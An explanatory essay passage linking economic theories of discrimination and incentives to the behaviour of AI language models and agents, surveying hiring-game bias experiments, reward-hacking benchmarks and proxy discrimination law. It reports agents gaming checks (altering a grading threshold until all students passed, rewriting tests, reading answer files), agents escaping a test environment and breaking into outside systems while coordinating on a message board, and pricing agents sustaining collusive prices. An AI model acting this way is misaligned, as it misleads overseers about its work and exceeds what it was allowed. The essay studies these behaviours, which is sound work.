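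The hiring rates are partly estimates, since nobody knows whether the company would have hired people it never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated those outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates are reliable only if the recruiters were not acting on useful information that the researchers couldn't see. The company assigned applications to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. The stricter screeners' picks did no better at interview, which suggests that the recruiters had no such information.

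Both algorithms beat the recruiters by a wide margin, so this company could have improved its hiring and its diversity together. But the prediction-only algorithm still beat the exploring one by five percentage points. The gap may have arisen because the exploring algorithm tried uncertain applicants. Or some of the patterns the prediction-only algorithm relied on may have been real, since nobody had designed these applicants' groups to be equal, as the groups in Toma City were.

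### Language models in the hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the Toma City hiring game to AI language models. The model plays a consultant to the mayor. In each of 40 rounds, it sees one job opening and four applicants, one from each group, recommends someone, and learns whether the hire earned a point. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and style of prompt, with the jobs in a different order each time.

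The jobs fall into four types, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. Wu and colleagues measured sorting with a stratification index. For each group, they calculated the entropy of its hires across the four types, which ranges from 0 if all the hires are of one type to 2 if they are spread evenly. The index is 2 minus the groups' average entropy, so it runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 when each group does only one type of job. Random hiring scores 0.25 instead of 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely split evenly across the types.

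People scored 0.84, based on data from the earlier experiment, and the frontier models of 2025 averaged 1.39. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest score of these models, 0.89, when it wrote out its reasoning first. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. In every model family tested, newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors. When answering directly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that looked fairer on BBQ, a standard test of social bias that uses single questions, tended to sort more in this game. Much better models are now available, so these scores may not describe current systems.

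The group label had no real value here because the researchers had set all success rates equal. The models mostly seem to have learned the sorting during the game, since the group that ended up with a given type of job varied between runs about as much as it did for people. To check whether the models had associated the invented names with the jobs from the start, Wu and colleagues asked each model for 400 separate recommendations without feedback. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and they found this reassuring because all were below 0.25. But 0.25 is the score chance produces in 40 hires, and in 400 it would produce about 0.02 if the groups were hired equally often. The highest score, from Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly, therefore suggests that this model may have had some associations from the start.

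Existing stereotypes matter more when the groups are real. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played a version with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group. They scored between 1.21 and 1.52, and the same groups tended to get the same jobs across runs.

Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models sort more because they draw more precise inferences from past results, and so return to a group that did well in a similar job. At a 90 percent success rate, this doesn't lower the score. When the researchers cut the rate to 10 percent, most models sorted less, as people had, but usually still more than chance would produce. In a version where success rates varied realistically between jobs, sorting by GPT-4o, the fairest model at the 10 percent rate, rose back to 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned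 first.

Another version tested whether sorting helps when groups really do differ. Each group had a 90 percent success rate in its best type of job and 75 percent in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and running 80 rounds did not help. Wu and colleagues blame poor exploration, but even an employer who explored perfectly evenly over 40 rounds would see only two or three hires from each group in each type of job, far too few to tell 90 percent from 75 percent.

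Extra information about applicants reduced sorting by group. In a version about placing refugees in cities, giving the models each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while giving them hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The researchers had assigned all these details at random, so the models may just have attributed their successes to something other than group.

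### Four changes to the prompt

Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce the sorting with four different prompts. One added the instruction "Try to be fair in your decisions." Another told the model it was an assistant that valued equality and fairness, among other things. A third described Toma City as a town with a shared norm of valuing diversity. The fourth said the mayor would pay a bonus for variety that would shrink each time the model hired from the same group for the same kind of job.

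Only the bonus reliably reduced sorting. With it, almost every model sorted less than random hiring would and less than people who had the same bonus, although Gemini still sorted heavily. The other three prompts sometimes reduced sorting, but by much less. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after the statement of values.

The size of the bonus helps explain this. A successful hire earned 1 point, and the bonus added 1 point for the first hire from a group in a given type of job, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Suppose a model has hired three Tufas and no Aimas for medical and teaching jobs, and it estimates that Tufas always succeed and Aimas succeed half the time. Another Tufa would then be worth 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 points, while an Aima would be worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The model should hire the Aima even though its estimate of Aimas' success rate is too low.

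The bonus therefore rewarded almost exactly what the stratification index measures. The low scores show that these models responded more to a payment than to a general appeal to fairness. They don't show that the models' beliefs became more accurate, because a model that follows the incentive will hire evenly whatever it believes. None of the prompts prohibited using the group label, so the experiment did not test whether the models would obey a clear ban.

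The bonus also required the models to consider each applicant's group. An American employer who copied it with real racial groups could conflict with the law she was trying to follow. Li and colleagues note that setting aside interview places by race, ethnicity or gender often faces legal challenges, and they consider it an advantage that their exploring algorithm doesn't need these categories.

A bonus for variety can also lower performance if the groups really differ. Wu and colleagues tested this by secretly making each group suited to one type of job. The bonus then reduced the number of successful hires because it discouraged the models from making correct matches. They conclude that it is hard to know when to use the bonus, since an employer often can't tell in advance whether the groups differ.

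## What does the theory predict about AI optimizers, and do they behave that way?

The group labels in Wu and colleagues' hiring game carried no information about the applicants, so the models gained nothing by using them. Developers of AI agents usually worry about the opposite case, in which a forbidden action, such as rewriting the tests that a program has to pass, raises the score. The forbidden action then replaces the group label, and the training reward or a performance target replaces profit.

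### Six predictions

Suppose an agent earns 1 point if a program passes its tests. Honest work succeeds with probability h, and rewriting the tests succeeds with probability 0.9. If both take the same effort, the gain from the forbidden means is

G = 0.9 − h

or zero when h is above 0.9. As before, the agent breaks the rule when G exceeds the expected penalty plus the norm cost, pF + n. Six predictions follow.

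- The agent needs no malice. Nothing in the inequality refers to hostility toward the developer or a wish to break rules.
- Violations become more common as G rises, because G then exceeds pF + n for more agents and on more tasks.
- Violations are most common where permitted means fail. On an impossible task, h is 0 and G reaches its maximum of 0.9.
- Violations become rarer as permitted means improve. If better tools raise h from 0.5 to 0.8, G falls from 0.4 to 0.1.
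- Stronger optimizers find more forbidden means. An agent that never looks at the test files can't rewrite them, however well it would pay.
- Competition favors whoever uses the forbidden means, because a higher score wins customers for a company and earns reinforcement for a behavior in training.

The theory implies that stronger agents will know of more forbidden strategies, but not that they will use them more often, because a stronger agent is also better at honest work. If a new version of the agent discovers how to rewrite the tests but also raises h from 0.3 to 0.95, the discovery gives it no advantage on this task.

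### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

Phelps's employer decides how to interpret what she knows about an applicant. The group label only helps her estimate the applicant's true skill, so it can't be worth more to her than knowing that skill. An agent chooses actions, and some actions, such as rewriting the tests, can produce the score directly. Phelps's formula for weighing a test score against a group average therefore doesn't apply to most agents, and only the definition of G carries over. Agents also have to find their forbidden means, whereas an employer can usually see an applicant's sex. An agent can also destroy evidence, which lowers the chance of detection, p.

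The theory also takes the employer's values as given, so she can respond to profit all her life without coming to care less about fairness. But training changes whatever plays the part of values in an AI system. If G is 0.4 and n is 0.5, the agent obeys the rule even without a penalty. During training it breaks the rule once by chance, earns the reward, and becomes slightly more likely to break it again. After many repetitions, it may behave as though n were 0.2. It will then break the rule on this task, and perhaps on others where G is 0.3. An economist who assumed a fixed n would miss both this change and the possibility that learned cheating spreads to other kinds of misconduct.

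Reward also differs from profit in that an employer profits from every good hire, while a model receives reward only during training. Once deployed, the model acts on its instructions and on the aims and habits it learned in training. Telling a model that a task is extremely important may therefore leave G unchanged.

### An economic theory of neglected duties

Economic research on incentive pay is also relevant. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured duties, workers shift their effort toward them. For example, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching good manners. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly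 to incentives.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the developer's evaluation covers only some of them. The agent gives each dimension the following weight:

measured: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

unmeasured: (1 − λ) × true weight

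The true weight is how much the developer cares about the dimension. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to goals the agent has adopted from the developer.

Suppose a developer cares equally about whether code passes its tests and whether other programmers can maintain it, so both true weights are 1. She measures only whether the code passes and gives that a reward weight of 1. Let λ be 0.5, and let quality equal the square root of effort. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. It does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which puts 80 percent into passing the tests and 20 percent into maintainability. The developer would have preferred an even split. If λ is 0.9, maintainability gets only 1 percent.

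Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind occurs whenever the evaluation misses something and λ is above zero. They conclude that reward hacking is an equilibrium, not a bug that developers can fix. But the proof doesn't establish how large the distortion is, and with a small λ it may hardly matter. They also wrongly claim that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true weight. For example, if three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, and the developer rewards the first at 1.2, the second at 5 and the third not at all, then with λ at 0.5 the agent gives the first only about 12 percent of its effort instead of a third, because the second is rewarded much more.

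Wang and Huang also argue that checks cover a smaller share of the quality of an agent's work as the agent gets more tools. Each tool may go wrong by itself or in combination with another. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who writes five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. Treating every combination as equally important is surely too pessimistic. Wang and Huang suggest testing the idea by giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality that nobody rewards, but their paper contains no experiments. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start spending effort on making their work harder to evaluate.

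The multitask model explains neglect better than rule-breaking, since an agent can write unmaintainable code without violating any instruction. But like statistical discrimination theory, it doesn't require malice, and it predicts that behavior follows the reward. All six predictions follow from ordinary reasoning about incentives, the kind Becker applied to crime, so an experiment that confirms them does not show that AI agents resemble discriminating employers in particular.

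Other predictions do come from statistical discrimination theory. It predicts that better information about individuals reduces reliance on the group label, by an amount that Phelps's formula gives, and that an optimizer will reconstruct a hidden label from permitted variables that correlate with it. The theory also explains how beliefs about a group can come true, or stay false, as the language models' beliefs did in Wu and colleagues' game. Statistical discrimination theory and the multitask model can have opposite implications for measurement. For Phelps's employer, a nearly perfect test removes the reason to use the label. In the multitask model, an employer who can measure one duty more accurately may tie more pay to it, and so draw effort away from the duties she can't measure.

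### Violations without malice or orders

ODCV-Bench, a benchmark first published in December 2025, places AI agents in 40 simulated workplaces such as hospitals, schools and finance departments. Each agent has files, software tools, and a performance target that is difficult to reach without violating the ethical or safety constraints it is given. One version of each scenario orders the agent to achieve the result, with wording such as "we must ensure," while the other states only the target and why it matters.

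In the school scenario, the agent has to evaluate students under a fixed grading policy, and at least 85 percent should pass. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, ran the grading program and reported the true pass rate of 71 percent. The larger gpt-oss-120b read the program's code, noticed that the passing grade was an adjustable setting, and tried different values until everybody passed.

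The latest version of the benchmark covers 12 models. Their violation rates range from 0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 have rates of at least 25 percent. Four AI models graded the runs on a scale from 0 to 5, with no human checking the grades, and a median grade of 3 or more counted as a violation.

The order made surprisingly little difference. In 473 cases, the same model completed both versions of a scenario:

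| Outcome | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Violation in neither version | 284 |
| Violation in both versions | 109 |
| Violation only when ordered to reach the target | 50 |
| Violation only when given the target alone | 30 |

Models committed violations in about 34 percent of runs with the order and 29 percent of runs without it, so a performance target was enough for most of these violations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a higher rate without the order (25 percent) than with it (17.5 percent), but each version had only 40 scenarios, so the difference could be chance.

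Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much of this either. When the models later graded their own runs, seven of the 11 that had committed violations judged at least 82 percent of those runs unethical, though they may not have considered ethics while they were working.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence on how models reason when they cheat. Among models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, typically about saving time or submitting something valid. One model reasoned that looking in a folder of precomputed answers would be more efficient than searching the raw data. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and the other 28 percent of episodes contained no justification. Still, the results support the prediction that agents can use forbidden means without malice. Unlike Becker's prejudiced employer,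 who gives something up in order to discriminate, these agents were pursuing the score.

Something besides the gain also affects how often models commit violations. Two ODCV-Bench scenarios involve almost the same work, checking whether research results meet statistical thresholds and writing a report. Models committed violations in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5 percent when it was for the renewal of a government research grant. Perhaps the models treat misleading a government agency as more serious, which would mean a higher n, or associate it with a higher risk of punishment. With only one scenario of each kind, some other detail could also be responsible.

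### More cheating when honest work is harder

Thaman ran the most direct test of G. He gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek long tasks such as repairing data or finding the cause of a software failure. Each task had a standard variant and a hard one with more data, misleading files and tighter limits on time and memory. Both variants had the same shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

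| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks. For a single model with a rate near zero, the increase could easily be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce an increase in all 13. The test has a weakness, because a longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to come across a shortcut. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, suggests that length matters. On its measure of reward hacking, the worst result was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. It attributes the increase more to the growing number of ways the parts have to fit together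 than to the difficulty of the individual parts.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of three puzzles in which the agent could cheat by using a file containing the answer or a bug in the game. They made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which reduces the chance of winning honestly without making the game longer. They made the other two puzzles harder by adding disks to one and shuffling the tiles more in the other. Cheating rose steadily over five levels of difficulty across most of the five models and three puzzles.

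The same relationship appears when researchers make honest work easier. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, where an agent has to train a program to make predictions. Agents cheated less as the datasets grew, probably because a larger dataset makes it easier to find a real pattern. The employer in Phelps's model likewise relies less on the group label when her test is more accurate.

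Honest work could not succeed in the benchmark tasks that contained no real pattern, yet the judges found cheating in only 16.3 percent of these cases. In tasks where the training and test data overlapped, the figures were above 70 percent. This difference seems to conflict with the theory's prediction, but the low figure may mean that the agents looked for a forbidden advantage and failed to benefit from it. They often read the test answers, and the judges didn't count this as cheating if the final submission made no use of the answers and performed at about the level of chance.

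A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Agents looked for the answers outside the test instead of solving the tasks as intended, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also shared information on an improvised message board. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

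This fits the prediction that violations are most common where permitted means fail. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because agents probably also spent longer on the unsolved tasks. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board, so extra time may explain part of the pattern. A task's record also does not prove that the task was impossible. But with a ratio as large as 47, task difficulty was very likely a major cause, and OpenAI names it as a significant factor.

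In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026) used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern of activity inside a model that becomes stronger as a task goes badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, this activity rose in the turns before the model cheated. Reducing it moderately in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B made cheating less common, but a larger reduction caused the model to read failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activity distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so it may show that a model is struggling but not whether it will cheat.

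G should also rise with the value of success. If passing the tests is worth R points instead of 1, then G is R × (0.9 − h), and doubling R doubles G. Roth and colleagues varied the stakes through the prompt. They told some agents only to win, others that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and others that their existence depended on winning. The differences were small, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under pressure. This counts against a simple link between stated stakes and cheating, but it doesn't show what larger rewards would do, because the agents weren't actually rewarded. A better test would be to train copies of the same model with different rewards for success and compare how often they cheat.

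The evidence supports the predictions that cheating is most common where permitted means fail and becomes less common as those means improve. It supports the broader prediction that cheating rises with G when the difficulty of honest work changes G, but not when statements about the stakes do. Thaman's instructions never prohibited the shortcuts, so his results mainly show how agents respond to the gain and are weaker evidence of how much a rule would deter them.

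### Do stronger optimizers cheat more?

Whether AI optimizers behave as the theory predicts depends on what makes them strong. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, cheated in 0.6 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent. The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. At each of the four companies, the models with a heavier emphasis on reinforcement learning and reasoning also cheated more than the company's other models. The models differ in other ways too, so Thaman doesn't treat this as proof that reinforcement learning is the cause. But the theory would predict this pattern if training on reward teaches models to look for whatever raises the score.

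On *SpecBench*, models with greater general ability, as measured by the broad multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, showed less reward hacking. In Roth and colleagues' games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, won about equally often without cheating, 58.3 and 56.9 percent of the time. But Claude cheated at an average rate of 9.5 percent and GLM at 25.9 percent.

ODCV-Bench includes both a larger and a smaller model from each of two families. In 12.5 percent of runs, gpt-oss-120b committed a violation where gpt-oss-20b had not, and the reverse happened in 5 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, with the larger one behaving worse in 1.2 percent of runs and better in 16.2 percent. In one case where the larger Qwen model behaved better, the agents had to recommend tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever while keeping the cost under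 $500. The smaller model left out a CT scan to meet the limit, while the larger one recognized a possible surgical emergency, included the scan, and accepted the bad cost score.

Both larger models identified more of the situation than the smaller ones. One identified a setting it could change to reach the target, and the other identified why the patient needed the scan. Newer models don't show a clear trend either. ODCV-Bench compares an older model with its successor in nine families, and violations rose in four and fell in five. Only two of the changes are clearly larger than sampling error, and both are increases, from 40.0 to 62.8 percent for Grok and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent for GPT.

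The evidence supports the claim that more capable optimizers find more forbidden strategies. Reading the grading program's code took more skill than running it, and OpenAI's agents found ways out of their test environment that the engineers had not known about. But the evidence contradicts the stronger claim that greater ability reliably leads to more violations. Greater ability also makes honest work easier, which lowers G, and the differences between equally capable models suggest that n varies a great deal.

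### Competition and high prices

Companies usually make more money when they agree to keep prices high, but competition law forbids such agreements. Pricing programs may also keep prices high without anyone designing them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion when learning or AI-based programs produce prices above the competitive level. It is less clear whether such prices break the law, because they may not involve an agreement in the legal sense.

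An employer who discriminates using an accurate group label profits from it whatever other employers do, but a seller who colludes by keeping its price high needs a rival who does the same. The seller can also earn more in the short run by undercutting that rival. Suppose two sellers split a profit of 10 each month, so each gets 5. If one cuts its price slightly, it takes the whole 10 this month, but a price war then leaves both with nothing in every later month. Cooperating forever is at least as good as taking 10 now only if a seller values profit next month at least half as much as the same profit this month. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) takes this dependence on patience as the starting point for its experiments on pricing agents.

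*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets all the customers. If neither seller thinks beyond the current period, they undercut each other until prices are close to cost. Most ordinary learning algorithms also ended up with prices near cost. One algorithm, UCB, often kept prices high, but 20 of the 21 pairings without it had competitive prices after ten million periods. Both sellers would have earned more at higher prices, so an optimizer can miss a profitable strategy when the profit depends on what its rival does.

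In one set-up, two language-model agents each chose a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. They kept prices well above cost. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars, and they sometimes rejected a price cut that would have raised profits immediately, because the rival might respond with lower prices. In another set-up, two agents revised their pricing plans only every 25 periods, and each worked from summaries of its own profits. These agents moved toward competitive prices.

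Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a related market where the sellers' goods differed. Hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history lowered prices much more than changing the form of the agent's answer. They ran each variation only five times, and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

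A company choosing pricing software cares most about how the software performs against rivals. The agents that revised their plans every 25 periods earned 71 to 72 percent of the total profit against four ordinary learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them, which is legal. The agents that tended to keep prices high did less well against a fast-learning rival that could work out what every possible price would have earned. The rival priced just below the agent and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

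In these matchups, agents gained more by undercutting than by holding a high price, which contradicts the prediction for strategies that need a cooperative rival. But competition doesn't protect customers in every market. When Bichler and colleagues paired different kinds of language-model agents, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices could remain above cost.

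The prediction has not been tested in a market for forbidden strategies that give an advantage whatever rivals do, such as cheating on a task. Hendrycks has argued that competition among developers and among agents will favor selfish agents, as Hochberg (2026) notes in *Fixed or just hidden?*. A test would require companies whose agents break rules to compete for customers with companies whose agents follow them, and none of these experiments included such competition.

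Behaviors also compete during training, where the most rewarded ones become more common. There is some support for the prediction here. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, submitted an exact copy and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the July incident and found that this general kind of cheating had become more common as training went on.

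## Does hiding the forbidden information stop its use?

Deleting group membership from the records stops a bank or an employer from using it only if nothing else in the records is related to it. Usually something is, and a firm that profits from accurate predictions has a reason to use that information instead.

### How a postcode takes over from a label

Suppose a bank wants to predict how much it will earn on each loan. It earns 10 on every loan to a member of group 1 and nothing on loans to members of group 0. Its customers live in two equally large postcodes, North and South. Group 1 makes up 80 percent of the customers in North and 20 percent of those in South. The postcode has no effect of its own on earnings.

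If the bank's program can see the group label, it predicts 10 or 0, is always right, and ignores the postcode. Now the bank deletes the label. In North, 80 percent of loans earn 10 and the rest earn nothing, so the best prediction is 8. In South it is 2. The postcode now carries a difference of 6. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because a variable in the model picks up part of the effect of one that is missing:

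difference between postcodes = postcode's own effect + group's effect × difference in group share = 0 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6

The postcode has become a proxy, a permitted variable that predicts an outcome partly because it is correlated with a forbidden one.

Deleting the label has shrunk the gap between the groups' average predictions from 10 to 3.6, with group 1 now at 6.8 and group 0 at 3.2. Members of group 0 who live in North gain a lot, but the majority, who live in South, still get a prediction of 2. The program has also become less accurate, with its average squared error rising from 0 to 16. If the bank ignored the postcode too and predicted 5 for everyone, the error would be 25, so the bank has good reason to keep the postcode.

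More data makes the proxy more accurate. Suppose the bank also knows which of two shops each customer uses, and that the shops also divide the groups 80 to 20, independently of where people live. A customer whose postcode and shop both suggest group 1 belongs to it 94 percent of the time, so the program predicts 9.4. The average gap between the groups grows back to 5.3, and the error falls to 11.8. If a regulator then bans postcodes, the program's predictions for customers of the two shops will still differ by 6.

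### Is proxy use inevitable?

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that AI will cause proxy discrimination on a large scale. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly for that reason. In the classic case, redlining, many American banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods after laws banned racial discrimination in finance. Redlining was deliberate, but Prince and Schwarcz's main concern is firms that discriminate by proxy without knowing it.

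Their example is a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group about testing for BRCA variants, which are genetic and predict certain cancers. The insurer only asked the program to predict claims. Membership predicts claims because it reveals something about a person's genes, and it would probably stop being useful if the program could see genetic test results.

Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the law bans the use of a predictive trait and no permitted variable captures the same information more directly. A learning program looks for any correlation that improves its predictions, whatever the reason for it. If the banned trait would improve them, so will anything that partly reveals the trait. Banning the obvious stand-ins, such as family medical history, leads the program to less obvious ones, such as shopping or television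 habits.

The strength of this argument depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, so no other measurement can make it irrelevant to an insurer. Sex predicts car accidents partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Knowing a driver's sex is useful while insurers can't observe care directly, but data from devices that record sudden braking may replace it. In a third case, an employer wants tall workers but doesn't know applicants' heights, and uses a program that infers sex from the films they watch. Once the program has their heights, inferring their sex doesn't improve its selections. Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy use possible in this case but not inevitable.

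So "inevitable" is accurate only if the program lacks a direct measure of the real cause and has enough data correlated with the banned trait. If each postcode were half group 1, for example, postcode would reveal nothing about group, and the bank's program would predict 5 everywhere. In a small dataset, the program may also be unable to distinguish a weak correlation from chance. Prince and Schwarcz expect both AI and datasets to keep growing, which would make the second condition easier to meet. But larger datasets may also contain the direct measures, and Prince and Schwarcz accept that more data could either increase or reduce the use of a banned trait that is only standing in for something measurable.

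A regulator can keep the second condition from being met if it hides almost everything. American health insurers may base premiums on only four factors: age, area, smoking, and whether the plan covers a family. An insurer can't do much with television habits under such a rule, but it also can't use harmless information that isn't on the list.

Judges use algorithms to predict whether defendants will commit crimes or miss court dates, and all the commonly used ones leave out race. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) tested such algorithms on data from New York City's system for deciding who stays in jail before trial. Nearly all the inputs were correlated with race, and they produced substantial proxy effects that put Black defendants at a disadvantage. Yang and Dobbie designed two algorithms without these effects, and both would have detained substantially fewer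 Black defendants than the common ones.

Courts are now considering this question in hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software filtered out people like him. Swisher recounts in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that a federal court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but certified a collective action in 2025. His claims that the software had an unlawful disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harmed protected groups regardless of intent, were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared in 2026. No court has yet found that the software used proxies.

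### What exactly makes a proxy wrong?

Almost everything about a person correlates with race or sex to some degree, so a law against proxies must specify which correlations it covers. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) compares three answers using two cases. One is a version of the Facebook example. In the other, a bank's program is never given data on race but uses postcodes to predict repayment, and it rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers.

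| What makes a variable a proxy | Facebook group | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the outcome because it is correlated with the protected trait | Yes | No |
| Past discrimination or injustice explains the correlation | Probably not | Yes |
| Someone chose it in order to select by the protected trait | No | No |

Hellman says that Prince and Schwarcz's definition does not count the postcode as a proxy, because postcodes also reveal wealth and income and so would still predict repayment if the bank took race into account. But Prince and Schwarcz require only that a variable's usefulness come "at least in part" from the protected trait. By that wording, the postcode is a proxy if race adds anything to its predictive power beyond wealth and income.

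The third answer comes from American constitutional law. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when almost 98 percent of veterans were men. The justices did not treat the law as sex discrimination, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. On this view, a learning program almost never uses a proxy, since nobody has told it to exclude anyone.

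Hellman thinks all three answers describe ways people use the word, and that no fact about proxies can settle which is right. People want to know whether the law should treat a decision based on postcode as if it were based on race. That depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects race. On the second question, Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a law bans even accurate predictions, its main purpose is to prevent certain outcomes for the protected group, so a proxy that causes the same outcomes defeats the law.

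European law is less concerned with intent. The EU's top court has held that pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex, so an employer who rejects a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly, whatever the employer's motive. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to algorithms by distinguishing a proxy's capacity to reveal a trait from its use. A program that recognizes faces could probably work out people's skin color from the same photographs, but that doesn't mean it relies on skin color to someone's disadvantage. Deleting the label for a trait doesn't change what the other variables can reveal about it. Whether the program uses them as proxies depends on whether doing so improves its score.

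Swisher proposes measuring how much a program's classifications reveal about people's protected traits, and presuming discrimination above some threshold. In the bank example, the postcode supplies about 28 percent of the information needed to know a customer's group. Nobody needs to find the one variable responsible to use the test, but it can't distinguish a proxy from a coincidence. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring program that scores applicants' vocabulary. If education improves vocabulary and also makes people less religious, the program will favor the less religious, although religion doesn't help it predict. Swisher's test could flag this program, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call it proxy discrimination.

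### Including the group in order to remove it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a remedy in which the bank includes the group label when it estimates its model, then averages the label out when it makes predictions.

With the label included, the program learns the true relationship:

predicted profit = 10 × group + 0 × postcode

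The postcode gets no weight, because the label already accounts for the whole difference. The bank then replaces each customer's group with the population average, which is 0.5, so everyone gets a prediction of 5. This removes the proxy effect but makes the predictions less accurate. In this example, the average squared error rises to 25, compared with 16 when the bank simply hid the label and 0 when it used the label.

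Banning the postcode along with the label would have given the same result. The method does better than a ban when the postcode also carries some legitimate information. For example, lending in North might be cheaper, which would add 2 to the profit on every loan there.

| Method | Prediction in North | Prediction in South | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use group and postcode | 12 or 2 | 10 or 0 | 0 |
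| Hide group, use postcode | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Estimate with group, then average it out | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| Ban both | 6 | 6 | 32 |

Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the real difference of 2 between the postcodes and removes the other 6, so they compare its accuracy with that of banning contentious variables outright. They illustrate the method with data from a U.S. program that profiles unemployed workers. Yang and Dobbie's two algorithms work similarly. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, both use race during estimation but leave out each defendant's race when making the decision.

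The method doesn't make the groups' results equal. In the table, group 1 still averages 6.6 and group 0 averages 5.4, because more of group 1 lives where lending is cheaper. The method also requires the bank to collect the information that the law forbids it to use. Prince and Schwarcz worry that a firm that learns how well race predicts profit may be tempted to discriminate on purpose, and that courts may see the procedure itself as discrimination. The calculation is also much harder for complicated AI models than for a simple formula, and regulators may lack the expertise to check it.

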